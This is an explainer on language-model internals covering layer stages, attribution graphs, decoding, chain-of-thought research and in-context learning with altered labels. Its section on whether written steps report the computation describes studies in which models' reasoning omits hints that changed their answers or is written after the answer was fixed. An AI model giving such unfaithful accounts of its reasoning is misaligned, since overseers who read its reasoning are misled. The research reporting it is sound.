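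One proposal is that the layers work in four stages, with blurred boundaries. In the early layers, attention goes mainly to the few preceding tokens, which would let the network join the pieces of a word or name. The next layers build up information about meaning, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction. From about halfway, more and more MLP units raise the probability of particular next tokens. In the final stage, units that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it.

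Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, in tests mostly on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the current prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. But skipping a second-half layer only at earlier positions barely changed predictions at later ones. If this holds generally, the keys and values that carry a prompt's effect forward get most of their useful content from the first half, and the second half mainly works on predicting the next token.

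It is less clear whether harder problems use more layers. Csordás and colleagues saw no sign of this in mathematics or in questions that link several facts, but Curth and colleagues found some evidence for it. In several of their larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, answers to short family stories became readable several layers before answers to long ones. Their comparison is cleaner because the stories differed only in the length of the chain and had one-token answers, but they call the evidence from pretrained models limited.

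### From Dallas to Austin

Some prompts require a model to combine facts that may rarely have appeared together in its training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies Texas or has memorised a link between the two cities.

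Single MLP units are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the MLPs, a method that the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* sets out. It has 30 million artificial units called features, of which only a few are active at a time, and many of them respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. From these the researchers drew a graph of which active features had raised or lowered the activity of which others. In simplified form, it had these links:

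- Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
- Features for "capital" activate a group that raises the probability of capital cities in general.
- The "Texas" group and the capital-city group together raise the probability of "Austin".

There were also direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a memorised association alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features led the model to output the capitals of other states, and suppressing the capital-city group led to completions that were not capitals. The researchers also suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Although the prompt still said Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced.

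Other groups have since found the same steps in open models. *ADAG* (2026) traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, which normally answers "Austin". Steering the group of units for capital cities made it answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability, as if it had stopped after the first step. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tried 100 such questions, half about US states and half about countries, and an automated search found the intermediate place in 97 of them. Suppressing it made the correct answer less likely and doubling its strength made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. The two-step route therefore occurs across many prompts, at least for capitals. This also fits the findings on depth, since two steps need only a few layers and Csordás and colleagues asked whether longer chains use more.

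The features also show where a model stores information for later use. When Claude had to continue "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word of the second line, but changing them elsewhere had no effect. A model can thus compute information at one token of the prompt, store it in the keys and values, and use it several words later.

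Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The replacement also reproduces the original model imperfectly. Some of the effects of suppressing one group of features on another follow automatically from how they set up the tests, so they rely most on changes in the model's actual output. A more basic limit is that the method copies the attention weights from the original model and holds them fixed, so the graph can show that information about Texas contributed to "Austin", but not why the heads gave weight to the positions that held it. Few-shot prompts depend heavily on how heads choose positions, because a head has to find the relevant demonstration before it can copy from it.

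## How does a next-token distribution become an answer, and why does writing out steps help?

The layers produce one vector at the last position of the prompt, and a program converts it into a single token. The program may repeat this thousands of times to write one answer.

### From the final vector to a token

The unembedding matrix W_U, the second of the two large matrices described earlier, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final vector after the usual rescaling:

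logit of token i = (row i of W_U) · Norm(final h)

Suppose the rescaled vector is (2, 1) and the vocabulary contains only "Austin", "Dallas" and "Texas", whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −2). The logits are then 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, by the same arithmetic as in the "drank a cup" example.

Many programs first divide the logits by a number T, the temperature:

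p(token i) = exp(logit i / T) / sum of exp(logit j / T) over all tokens j

At T = 0.5 the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, and their exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1. Lowering the temperature therefore widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and raising it narrows the gap, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
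| Austin | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.506 | 0.731 |
| Dallas | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.307 | 0.269 |
| Texas | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.186 | 0 |

The program still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 it would pick "Dallas" about one time in four, and as T approaches zero it gives the same result as greedy decoding. Apart from small rounding differences, the forward pass produces the same probabilities each time it runs on the same prompt, so when that prompt gets two different answers, the random draw is usually the reason.

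*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that text that maximises probability is more predictable than human writing and tends to repeat itself, while plain sampling picks too many unlikely words. Softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, so thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a small chance of being picked. If those chances add up to 1% at every step, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one unsuitable token.

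Top-p sampling, which the same paper introduced, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the program keeps "Austin" and "Dallas", whose probabilities add up to 0.910, drops "Texas", and rescales the remaining two. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) describes an older method, top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. The top-p set can shrink to one token when that token has nearly all the probability, and grow to about a thousand when many continuations are plausible.

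### How an early token commits the rest

The chosen token joins the input and the network runs again, in a loop that stops when the model produces the special token that ends its message. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

p(answer | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and "A" a probability of 0.4 as the first word, and the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding starts with "The", so its answer has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, while the best answer beginning with "A" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

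The loop also never goes back to change a token. Once the model has written "Yes", it continues from that word as it would from the user's own words. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on questions that often took several steps to work out. The models began with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% and 98.40% of their answers, respectively, and then wrote an explanation to fit.

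Most tokens commit the model to much less. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measured how widely Qwen3.5-9B spread its probability at each position in an answer. At an early position with a wide spread, the choice of token settled that the answer would be about Britain, and at a later one it settled on the name Nicola. The earlier words almost determined the words in between. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls tokens at such positions forking tokens and suggests that the outcome may in effect be settled as the model writes. That can't be true of every answer, because in the rhyming experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the line that ended with it.

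### The first experiments with written steps

A model that answers in its first token has a single forward pass to find the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) found that a prompt could make models delay the answer. They wrote eight demonstrations of school mathematics problems, each with a worked solution before the answer. One asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. Where an ordinary demonstration would give only the answer, 11, theirs first explained that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11.

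The test problem was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After ordinary demonstrations, the model answered 27. After demonstrations with solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, got a similar effect without demonstrations. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer, let the model continue, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and ran the model again to get the final answer. In the table, the rows with eight demonstrations are from Wei and colleagues, and the rows with "Let's think step by step" are from Kojima and colleagues.

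| Model | Prompt for steps | Task | Direct answer (% correct) | With steps (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | Eight demonstrations | School word problems (GSM8K) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | Eight demonstrations | GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA, 420 million weights | Eight demonstrations | GSM8K | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | The sentence | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
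| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | The sentence | Arithmetic in several steps (MultiArith) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | The sentence | Tracking three shuffled objects | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) | The sentence | Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The PaLM results are clearer evidence about behaviour a model was not explicitly trained for than those from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and their scores fell.

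Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the method mattered. When the model wrote a row of dots equal in length to the equation it needed, it did about as well as with no steps. It did no better when the same worked solutions appeared in the prompt but came after the answers. So the benefit came from the content of what the model wrote before answering. Writing only the equation helped with problems of one or two steps but hardly at all on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is turning the story into an equation.

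Some of the reported gains from writing out steps depend on how the prompt asks for the final answer. Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on yes-or-no questions that need background facts, such as whether a pear would sink in water. Without steps, it scored 12.7% when one phrase asked for the final answer and 54.3% with another. Guessing would get about half of the questions right, so the lower score probably reflects trouble with the answer format. With written steps, the model scored 42 points higher than it did with the first phrase, but 2 points lower than with the second.

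### Why a single pass is limited

A model with 60 layers runs them in sequence and then has to produce a token. Within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A later position can use what an earlier one had computed by the same layer, but layer 10 can't use a result that first appears in layer 50, at any position. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer, as a new embedding that all 60 layers can process.

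If the model writes 100 tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of computation grows from 60 layers to 101 × 60 = 6,060. But only the chosen token goes back to the first layer, and it carries little information. In gpt-oss, a choice among 201,088 tokens carries at most 17.6 bits, while the vector behind that choice has 2,880 numbers. Keys and values carry much more, but a later position can use them only from the same layer upwards. This also explains the experiment with dots, since extra dots give the network more positions to work on in parallel but carry no results back to the first layer.

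Writing out steps helps a model track a changing state. Suppose five cups in a row hold the letters A to E. Swapping cups 1 and 3 turns ABCDE into CBADE, swapping 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping 1 and 2 gives BCEDA. If the model writes down the order after every swap, each step needs only the latest order and the next swap, however many swaps there are. If it doesn't, it has to combine all the swaps inside its layers.

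A model can save depth by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand instructions take 10 rounds and a million take 20, so a long enough list still needs more rounds than the network has layers. Some long lists avoid this problem. For example, to find the remainder when the sum of many numbers is divided by 7, a model can add the numbers in any order, and there are known ways to do that at a fixed depth.

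### What the proofs establish

Two groups of researchers turned this reasoning into theorems. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve with a given number of written steps as the input length n grows.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰ |
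| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Everything that a finite-state machine can, including the cups |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by circuits with fixed depth, polynomial size, and gates for AND, OR, NOT and majority vote. It is broad enough to include multiplying two long numbers. Complexity theorists generally assume, but have not proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than another class called NC¹. If they are right, tracking the cups is outside TC⁰. A finite-state machine is a device with a fixed number of possible states that reads its input one symbol at a time and updates its state. For five cups, the states are the 120 possible orders.

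To prove that written steps add computational power, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer with a memory tape. Each token records one step of the machine, and attention recovers what an earlier step wrote at the current place on the tape. The construction assumes numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the text length. It also assumes attention heads that weight their selected positions equally, a mask that hides the current position, and a slightly generalised form of normalisation. The limits on what a transformer can solve hold without these last three assumptions.

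Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result by a different method, using numbers of fixed precision. They proved that T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. In their construction, each token is the output of one gate. The position encoding specifies the next gate and where to find its two inputs, attention fetches them, and the MLP combines them. The construction needs vectors whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length, and it allows a different set of weights for every input length. With fixed precision and no written steps, a transformer can't tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones.

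Li and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on a problem like the cups, in which each instruction can rearrange all five objects. The models solved the task when they wrote out steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Worked solutions also give a model more to learn from, which could have explained the improvement, so the researchers trained control models to predict the intermediate results without being able to read them back. These models still could not solve the task well.

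According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. But the theorems concern which weights could exist, and training on ordinary text may not find them. The limits also apply to inputs that grow without bound, whereas a GSM8K problem takes a handful of operations, perhaps few enough for one pass. The depth argument is therefore strong for long chains of updates but weaker for school mathematics. Written steps may help there partly for a simpler reason, which is that a continuation such as "23 − 20 = 3" is easier to predict than the answer "9" straight after a story about apples.

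### From a prompt to a default

In 2022, users had to ask a model to write out its steps. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had trained its o1 models by reinforcement learning to think before they answer (*Exstill*, 2026). This kind of training raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, for instance by reaching the correct answer. The o1 models wrote long chains of thought in which they tried different strategies and recognised their own mistakes. Every frontier model now reasons in this way, and the strongest open models do it by default. Users can often set how much effort the model makes, and they pay for the reasoning tokens as output. Base models may need only a small cue to start reasoning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's reply raised its score on competition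 mathematics from 42% to 78%.

Asking a model to write out steps helps more with some tasks than others. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic, as one would expect if writing out steps lets the model do more serial computation.

Recent models sometimes reason step by step even when asked for only the final answer, which makes it hard to say what counts as a direct answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. For one, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For the other, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off after 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.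 When the prompt only asked for the final answer, 29 open-weight models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the competition problems in MATH-500, and about two-thirds of those longer replies contained reasoning.

Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode switched off, exceeded the limit on 79% of the problems. Asking it to think step by step raised its score by 2.7 points over the answers it was asked to keep short, but by 16.0 points over the forced answers. The sentence from 2022 therefore adds little for such a model, though the written reasoning still helps considerably. Forcing the opening of a reply can itself disturb a model, so the 16.0-point gain may not be due to reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from Wikipedia passages, the median gain was only 0.7 points.

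Demonstrations can stop a model from reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five GSM8K questions with only their final answers before the test question, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell by 5.67 points on average. When the models were forced to answer without reasoning, the same demonstrations raised accuracy by 2.87 points. A few-shot prompt can therefore lower a score because the model copies the short answers in the examples. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow users to switch reasoning off.

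### Do the written steps report the computation?

Written reasoning may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like one. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that ended in a correct answer, and all but two were also logically correct, but this doesn't show that the network reached its answers that way. The theorems don't show it either, because they require only that tokens carry results forward, whatever the words mean to a human reader.

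*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) distinguishes between whether the written reasoning discloses what influenced the answer and whether the answer depends on that reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured disclosure in 12 open-weight reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favours a certain answer. The reasoning often left out hints that had changed the model's answer. It mentioned them in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. These rates depend partly on how replies are classified, and three methods applied to the same replies gave overall figures up to 12.9 points apart.

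Whether an answer depends on the written steps is harder to measure, because the model may have found the answer before writing anything. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a question to Gemma-3-4B whose answer is Canberra. At the question mark, the logit lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 27 of 34 onward, long before the model writes "Australia" in its reasoning. The causal mask prevents later text from affecting that position, so the model had the answer once it had read the question.

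*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same thing in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. It used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal vectors. On easy questions that mostly test recall, the probes could predict the answer far earlier than a second model could by reading the written reasoning. The reasoning written after the probes could predict the answer contributed little to it. Stopping once the probe was confident cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, with similar accuracy.

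On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they could save only up to 30%, and there they found signs of genuine reasoning. Remarks such as "aha" and changes of direction occurred almost only in replies where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, so both seem to reflect real uncertainty. This fits the argument from depth, since a model can recall one fact in a single pass but may need the written text to connect several. It also suggests that the written reasoning is most informative on problems the model can't solve without it.

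## What does a model take from the examples in its prompt?

A few-shot prompt supplies several kinds of information together. Suppose one contains 16 film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a new review without a label. The reviews show what kind of input to expect, the labels show which answers are possible, and the layout shows that a label comes after each review. Only the pairing of each review with its label shows the mapping from input to output. A conventional learning program needs examples mainly for this mapping, but a language model may have already learned it in training. Researchers test which information a model uses by changing one kind and keeping the others the same.

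Most of these experiments change the labels:

| Labels | "A joy to watch" | "Dull and far too long" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative |
| Random | decided by a coin toss | decided by a coin toss |
| Flipped | negative | positive |
| Invented | foo | bar |

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, prompts with 16 demonstrations. They tested most of the models on 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Prompts with random labels still generally worked better than prompts with no demonstrations, so most of the benefit came from something other than the mapping from inputs to labels.

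Changing other parts of the demonstrations often lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the inputs with sentences from unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. Showing only the inputs or only the labels gave results close to or worse than showing no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that if "learning" means picking up the mapping from inputs to labels in the examples, their models did not learn new tasks from a prompt.

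That conclusion is too strong, partly because it rests on averages. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) repeated the test on 17 datasets with slightly different settings. In one set-up, accuracy fell by an average of 0.31 points for each percentage point increase in wrong labels. On a hate-speech dataset, the model GPT-J scored about 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Labels mattered least on datasets where the model was hardly better than guessing in the first place. It had little accuracy to lose on these, so including them in an average makes labels look less important than they are.

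Random labels can also affect a model without changing its accuracy. If they lower the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60, the model still gets the question right, but the log-probability falls by 0.46 nats. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured log-probabilities in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, using every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. With random labels, the largest model they tested, LLaMa-2 70B, did worse on all nine tasks. The log-probability fell by 0.51 nats on film reviews, which divides the probability of the right label by about 1.7. It fell by 0.80 nats on news topics, but by only 0.04 on one test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Random labels did more harm in larger models and longer prompts. Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 demonstrations, and only one of their models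 had more than 20 billion weights.

### Flipped and invented labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, give a model a consistent mapping to learn, but the mapping contradicts what the words mean. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested flipped labels with 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the true labels. On a task with two labels, a model that ignores the flip keeps its accuracy, while one that adopts the new mapping scores below 50%. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, and to as low as 31% for PaLM. It fell only to about chance for the original GPT-3 models, and often changed little for smaller models.

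The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was near chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion.

These results are compatible with those of Min and colleagues. In a task with two labels, random labelling flips about half of the examples. Around eight of 16 demonstrations support the usual meaning of "positive" and eight contradict it, so the prompt contains no consistent alternative and the model can rely on what it learned in training. When every label is flipped, all the examples contradict the usual meaning in the same way. Model size also matters. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested were small, and the largest, GPT-3, did not adopt flipped labels either.

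In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) divide learning from examples in a prompt into two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the set of labels, and task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs. They measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with arbitrary digits as labels. Across 16 datasets, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above guessing with eight randomly labelled examples. Accuracy with random labels hardly rose with model size or more examples, while accuracy with digits rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did about as well with digits as with the correct words.

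Smaller models can still respond to flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct eight demonstrations and again scored it against the true labels:

| Task | No demonstrations (% correct) | Eight correct labels (% correct) | Eight flipped labels (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
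| Same question or not (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |

On film reviews, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time, so it had given up the old mapping without reliably adopting the new one. In the last row, eight demonstrations with wrong labels raised accuracy by 31 points, so they must have helped in some way other than by showing correct labels, perhaps by making the task or the form of the answer clearer. There is also no fixed size below which models can't learn a flipped mapping. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that two models with just over a billion weights, neither a standard transformer, learned flipped labels on some tasks.

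Researchers disagree about whether large models can completely override their training. Kossen and colleagues found that models could predict flipped labels better than chance, but less confidently than ordinary labels, and that adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models in words that the labels were flipped helped only at first. A model can therefore follow the new mapping most of the time while the old one still affects its probabilities. When the labels were A and B, models learned either assignment equally easily. They needed more examples than for ordinary labels and fewer than for flipped ones, as one would expect if both the demonstrations and earlier training affect the answer.

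Training a model to follow instructions complicates the effect of size. In the Google tests, instruction-tuned versions of PaLM did better with "foo" and "bar" than the base models, by 9.6 points for the smallest, but they never fell below chance with flipped labels. The training seems to have strengthened the models' reliance on the usual meanings of words as well as their ability to learn new ones. However, text-davinci-002, which is also instruction-tuned, adopted the flipped labels readily. The largest models in these flipped-label tests date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would respond.

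### Possible answers and familiar inputs

The set of labels in a prompt can matter more than the meaning of the test input. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion weights) eight short descriptions of cats and dogs as demonstrations. When all eight were labelled "cat", the models correctly identified at most 12% of dog descriptions, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. This may be a reasonable inference, because eight identical labels are good evidence that the answer is always "cat".

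Liu's experiment with varied nonsense labels is harder to explain that way. The eight labels came from foo, bar, vex, nit and orb, with no rule connecting them to the animals. The four models tested gave those five words 42% to 67% of the probability, and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. The models had largely adopted the set of answers even though there was no mapping to learn.

This also helps explain why random labels reduce accuracy so little. They come from the normal set of answers, so the right answer remains available. A single example can be enough to make an answer available. Qwen3-8B identified 42% of dog descriptions when the prompt had seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but none when all eight labels were "cat".

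Correct demonstrations can make a model less accurate. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used 32 film reviews as demonstrations and edited some of them so that "I can say … this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", changing the label to "negative". The labels were still correct, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the level with no demonstrations. The effect was strongest in smaller models, on harder tasks and when the researchers edited more of the examples. Adding irrelevant numbers to mathematics problems in the demonstrations could also lower scores, even though the worked solutions remained correct.

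Qiu and colleagues suggest that many negated examples make a model treat reversal as part of the task, so it may reverse the sentiment of a test review that has no negation. They explicitly told the models to classify sentiment, which makes confusion about the task itself a less likely cause. Their tests included models from the recent Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families, so newer training has not removed this sensitivity to the kind of input.

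### Order, format and number

Reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer, whereas a learner that treats its examples as an unordered set would give the same answer in any order. This difference is one objection to comparing prompting with ordinary gradient descent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, describe early work in which reordering the examples changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of points. They also cite a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues, in which some orders gave nearly the best known results and others left a model close to guessing.

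In their own tests, order had a smaller but persistent effect. They took ten sets of examples in ten orders each and tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, along with GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5. Reordering the same examples gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points in accuracy, and changing the examples gave 2.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, accuracy would typically differ by about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 against 2.0 points).

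No order of examples was best in general. On classification tasks, Li and colleagues tried 16 to 32 orders on a separate set of labelled questions and found one that reached more than 98% of the best order's accuracy. But the order that worked best for one mathematics test did no better than a random order on another.

Position explains part of the effect. Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels, or from flipped to ordinary, halfway through a prompt. After equal numbers of each, the models' predictions tended to follow whichever mapping came last. So an instruction or demonstration near the test input can outweigh an equally clear one further back.

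Format also matters, although elaborate prompts are not always better. Min and colleagues found that templates written for each dataset did not consistently beat a minimal layout. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) tested how well five models with 3 to 9 billion weights judged whether one sentence follows from another. Simple prompts matched or beat more elaborate methods from earlier work. When the prompt contained only one example, its label made a considerable difference for most of the models, and an example in which the second sentence did follow from the first worked best.

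The number of demonstrations worth including depends on what the model has to get from them. For familiar tasks, Min and colleagues saw little improvement after eight, and Dikaios and colleagues found that a few representative examples often did as well as more. A few examples are enough to show the set of answers and the layout, but a new mapping from inputs to answers usually takes more. When Pan and colleagues used digits as labels, the larger models they tested kept improving with more examples. The effect of flipped labels also grew with their number. On sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

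Accuracy can level off while the model is still learning from the prompt. In tests by Kossen and colleagues, the probability of the correct label kept rising after accuracy had stopped improving. Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations may also overcome biases from a model's training, and Liu cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), by Agarwal and colleagues, as evidence that they can. It is an open question whether they would also overcome the effect of identical labels. In Liu's one test with 16 demonstrations instead of eight, Pythia-1B still got none of the dog descriptions right.

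### Learning something that was not in the training text

A model that learns from examples in its prompt to label good reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar" has learned new names, but it could already tell good reviews from bad. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "skill learning" only for cases where the rule that generated the examples was absent from training.

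Kossen and colleagues tested models on private messages that two of them had exchanged. The models had to say who wrote each message. They may have had a general idea of writing style, but they could not have known how these two people write to each other. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the LLaMa-2 models improved with size and with more examples. This is strong evidence against the view that examples in a prompt only identify a task the model can already perform.

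Numerical functions allow a more exact comparison. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew random curves, gave Qwen3 models up to 49 noisy points from each, and asked for the value at a new point. They compared the answers with those of Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that starts with an assumption about how closely nearby values are related. A formula called a kernel states the assumption. One of the kernels they used is

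k(δ) = σ² exp(−δ² / 2ℓ)

where δ is the distance between two inputs, σ² sets how much the values vary and ℓ is the length scale. If there is one known point and no noise, the predicted value is the known value times k(δ)/σ². Suppose that the known value is 1 and the new point is two units away. With ℓ = 1 the prediction is exp(−2) = 0.14, and with ℓ = 8 it is exp(−0.25) = 0.78. A learner that expects a short length scale therefore assumes that each point says little about its neighbours.

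The regression had an advantage because the researchers gave it the kernel that had generated the curves, but the language models' errors generally approached the regression's as the number of points grew. The models' errors were also well below those expected from copying the value of the nearest known point, so the models were doing more than looking up a similar example. The model with 14 billion weights did better than the one with 8 billion, but increasing the size to 32 billion made no significant difference.

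Akata and colleagues then asked which assumptions would make the models' predictions most probable. For curves with one input, a kernel for very rough functions fitted best at first, but it also fitted best when the predictions came from a regression that assumed smooth curves, because it allows a wider range of values. After a correction for this, smoother kernels fitted better in some cases, but the preference for short length scales remained. This means that, with few points to go on, the models filled the gaps as if values changed quickly from place to place. Further training on smooth curves shifted the preference and reduced the 8-billion-weight model's errors on new curves of that kind.

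### What an explanation has to account for

- Demonstrations can help when their labels are random, and in one case they helped when every label was wrong.
- Models tend to answer from the set of labels in the prompt, even when the labels are nonsense.
- The pairing of inputs with labels does affect predictions, and usually more so in larger models and longer prompts.
- Ordinary labels are easier to learn than invented ones, and invented ones are easier than flipped ones.
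- Correct demonstrations can lower accuracy if their inputs differ in kind from the test input.
- The order of the examples changes the answer, and later examples tend to count for more.
- A few examples are often enough for a familiar task, while a new mapping benefits from more.
- Models can learn some distinctions and numerical functions that training cannot have supplied, and they favour some functions over others.

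## Which parts of the network read the examples?

Only attention heads can carry information from the demonstrations to the last position, and they may do so in several steps. Researchers look for these heads by changing a head's output and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Induction heads

One simple way to use a prompt is to predict that sequences in it will repeat. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", then "Dursley" is a good guess after the next "Mrs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a pair of heads in different layers that makes this kind of prediction. When the text has the form A B … A, the pair predicts that B comes next.

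- In an earlier layer, a head gives its weight at every position to the token just before, and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at B now also holds the information that A came before it.
- In a later layer, the induction head computes its query from the second A and its keys from the copied information. The key at B matches, so B gets most of the weight.
- The value at B holds B's identity. Once the head has added it to the vector at the second A, the logit for B rises.

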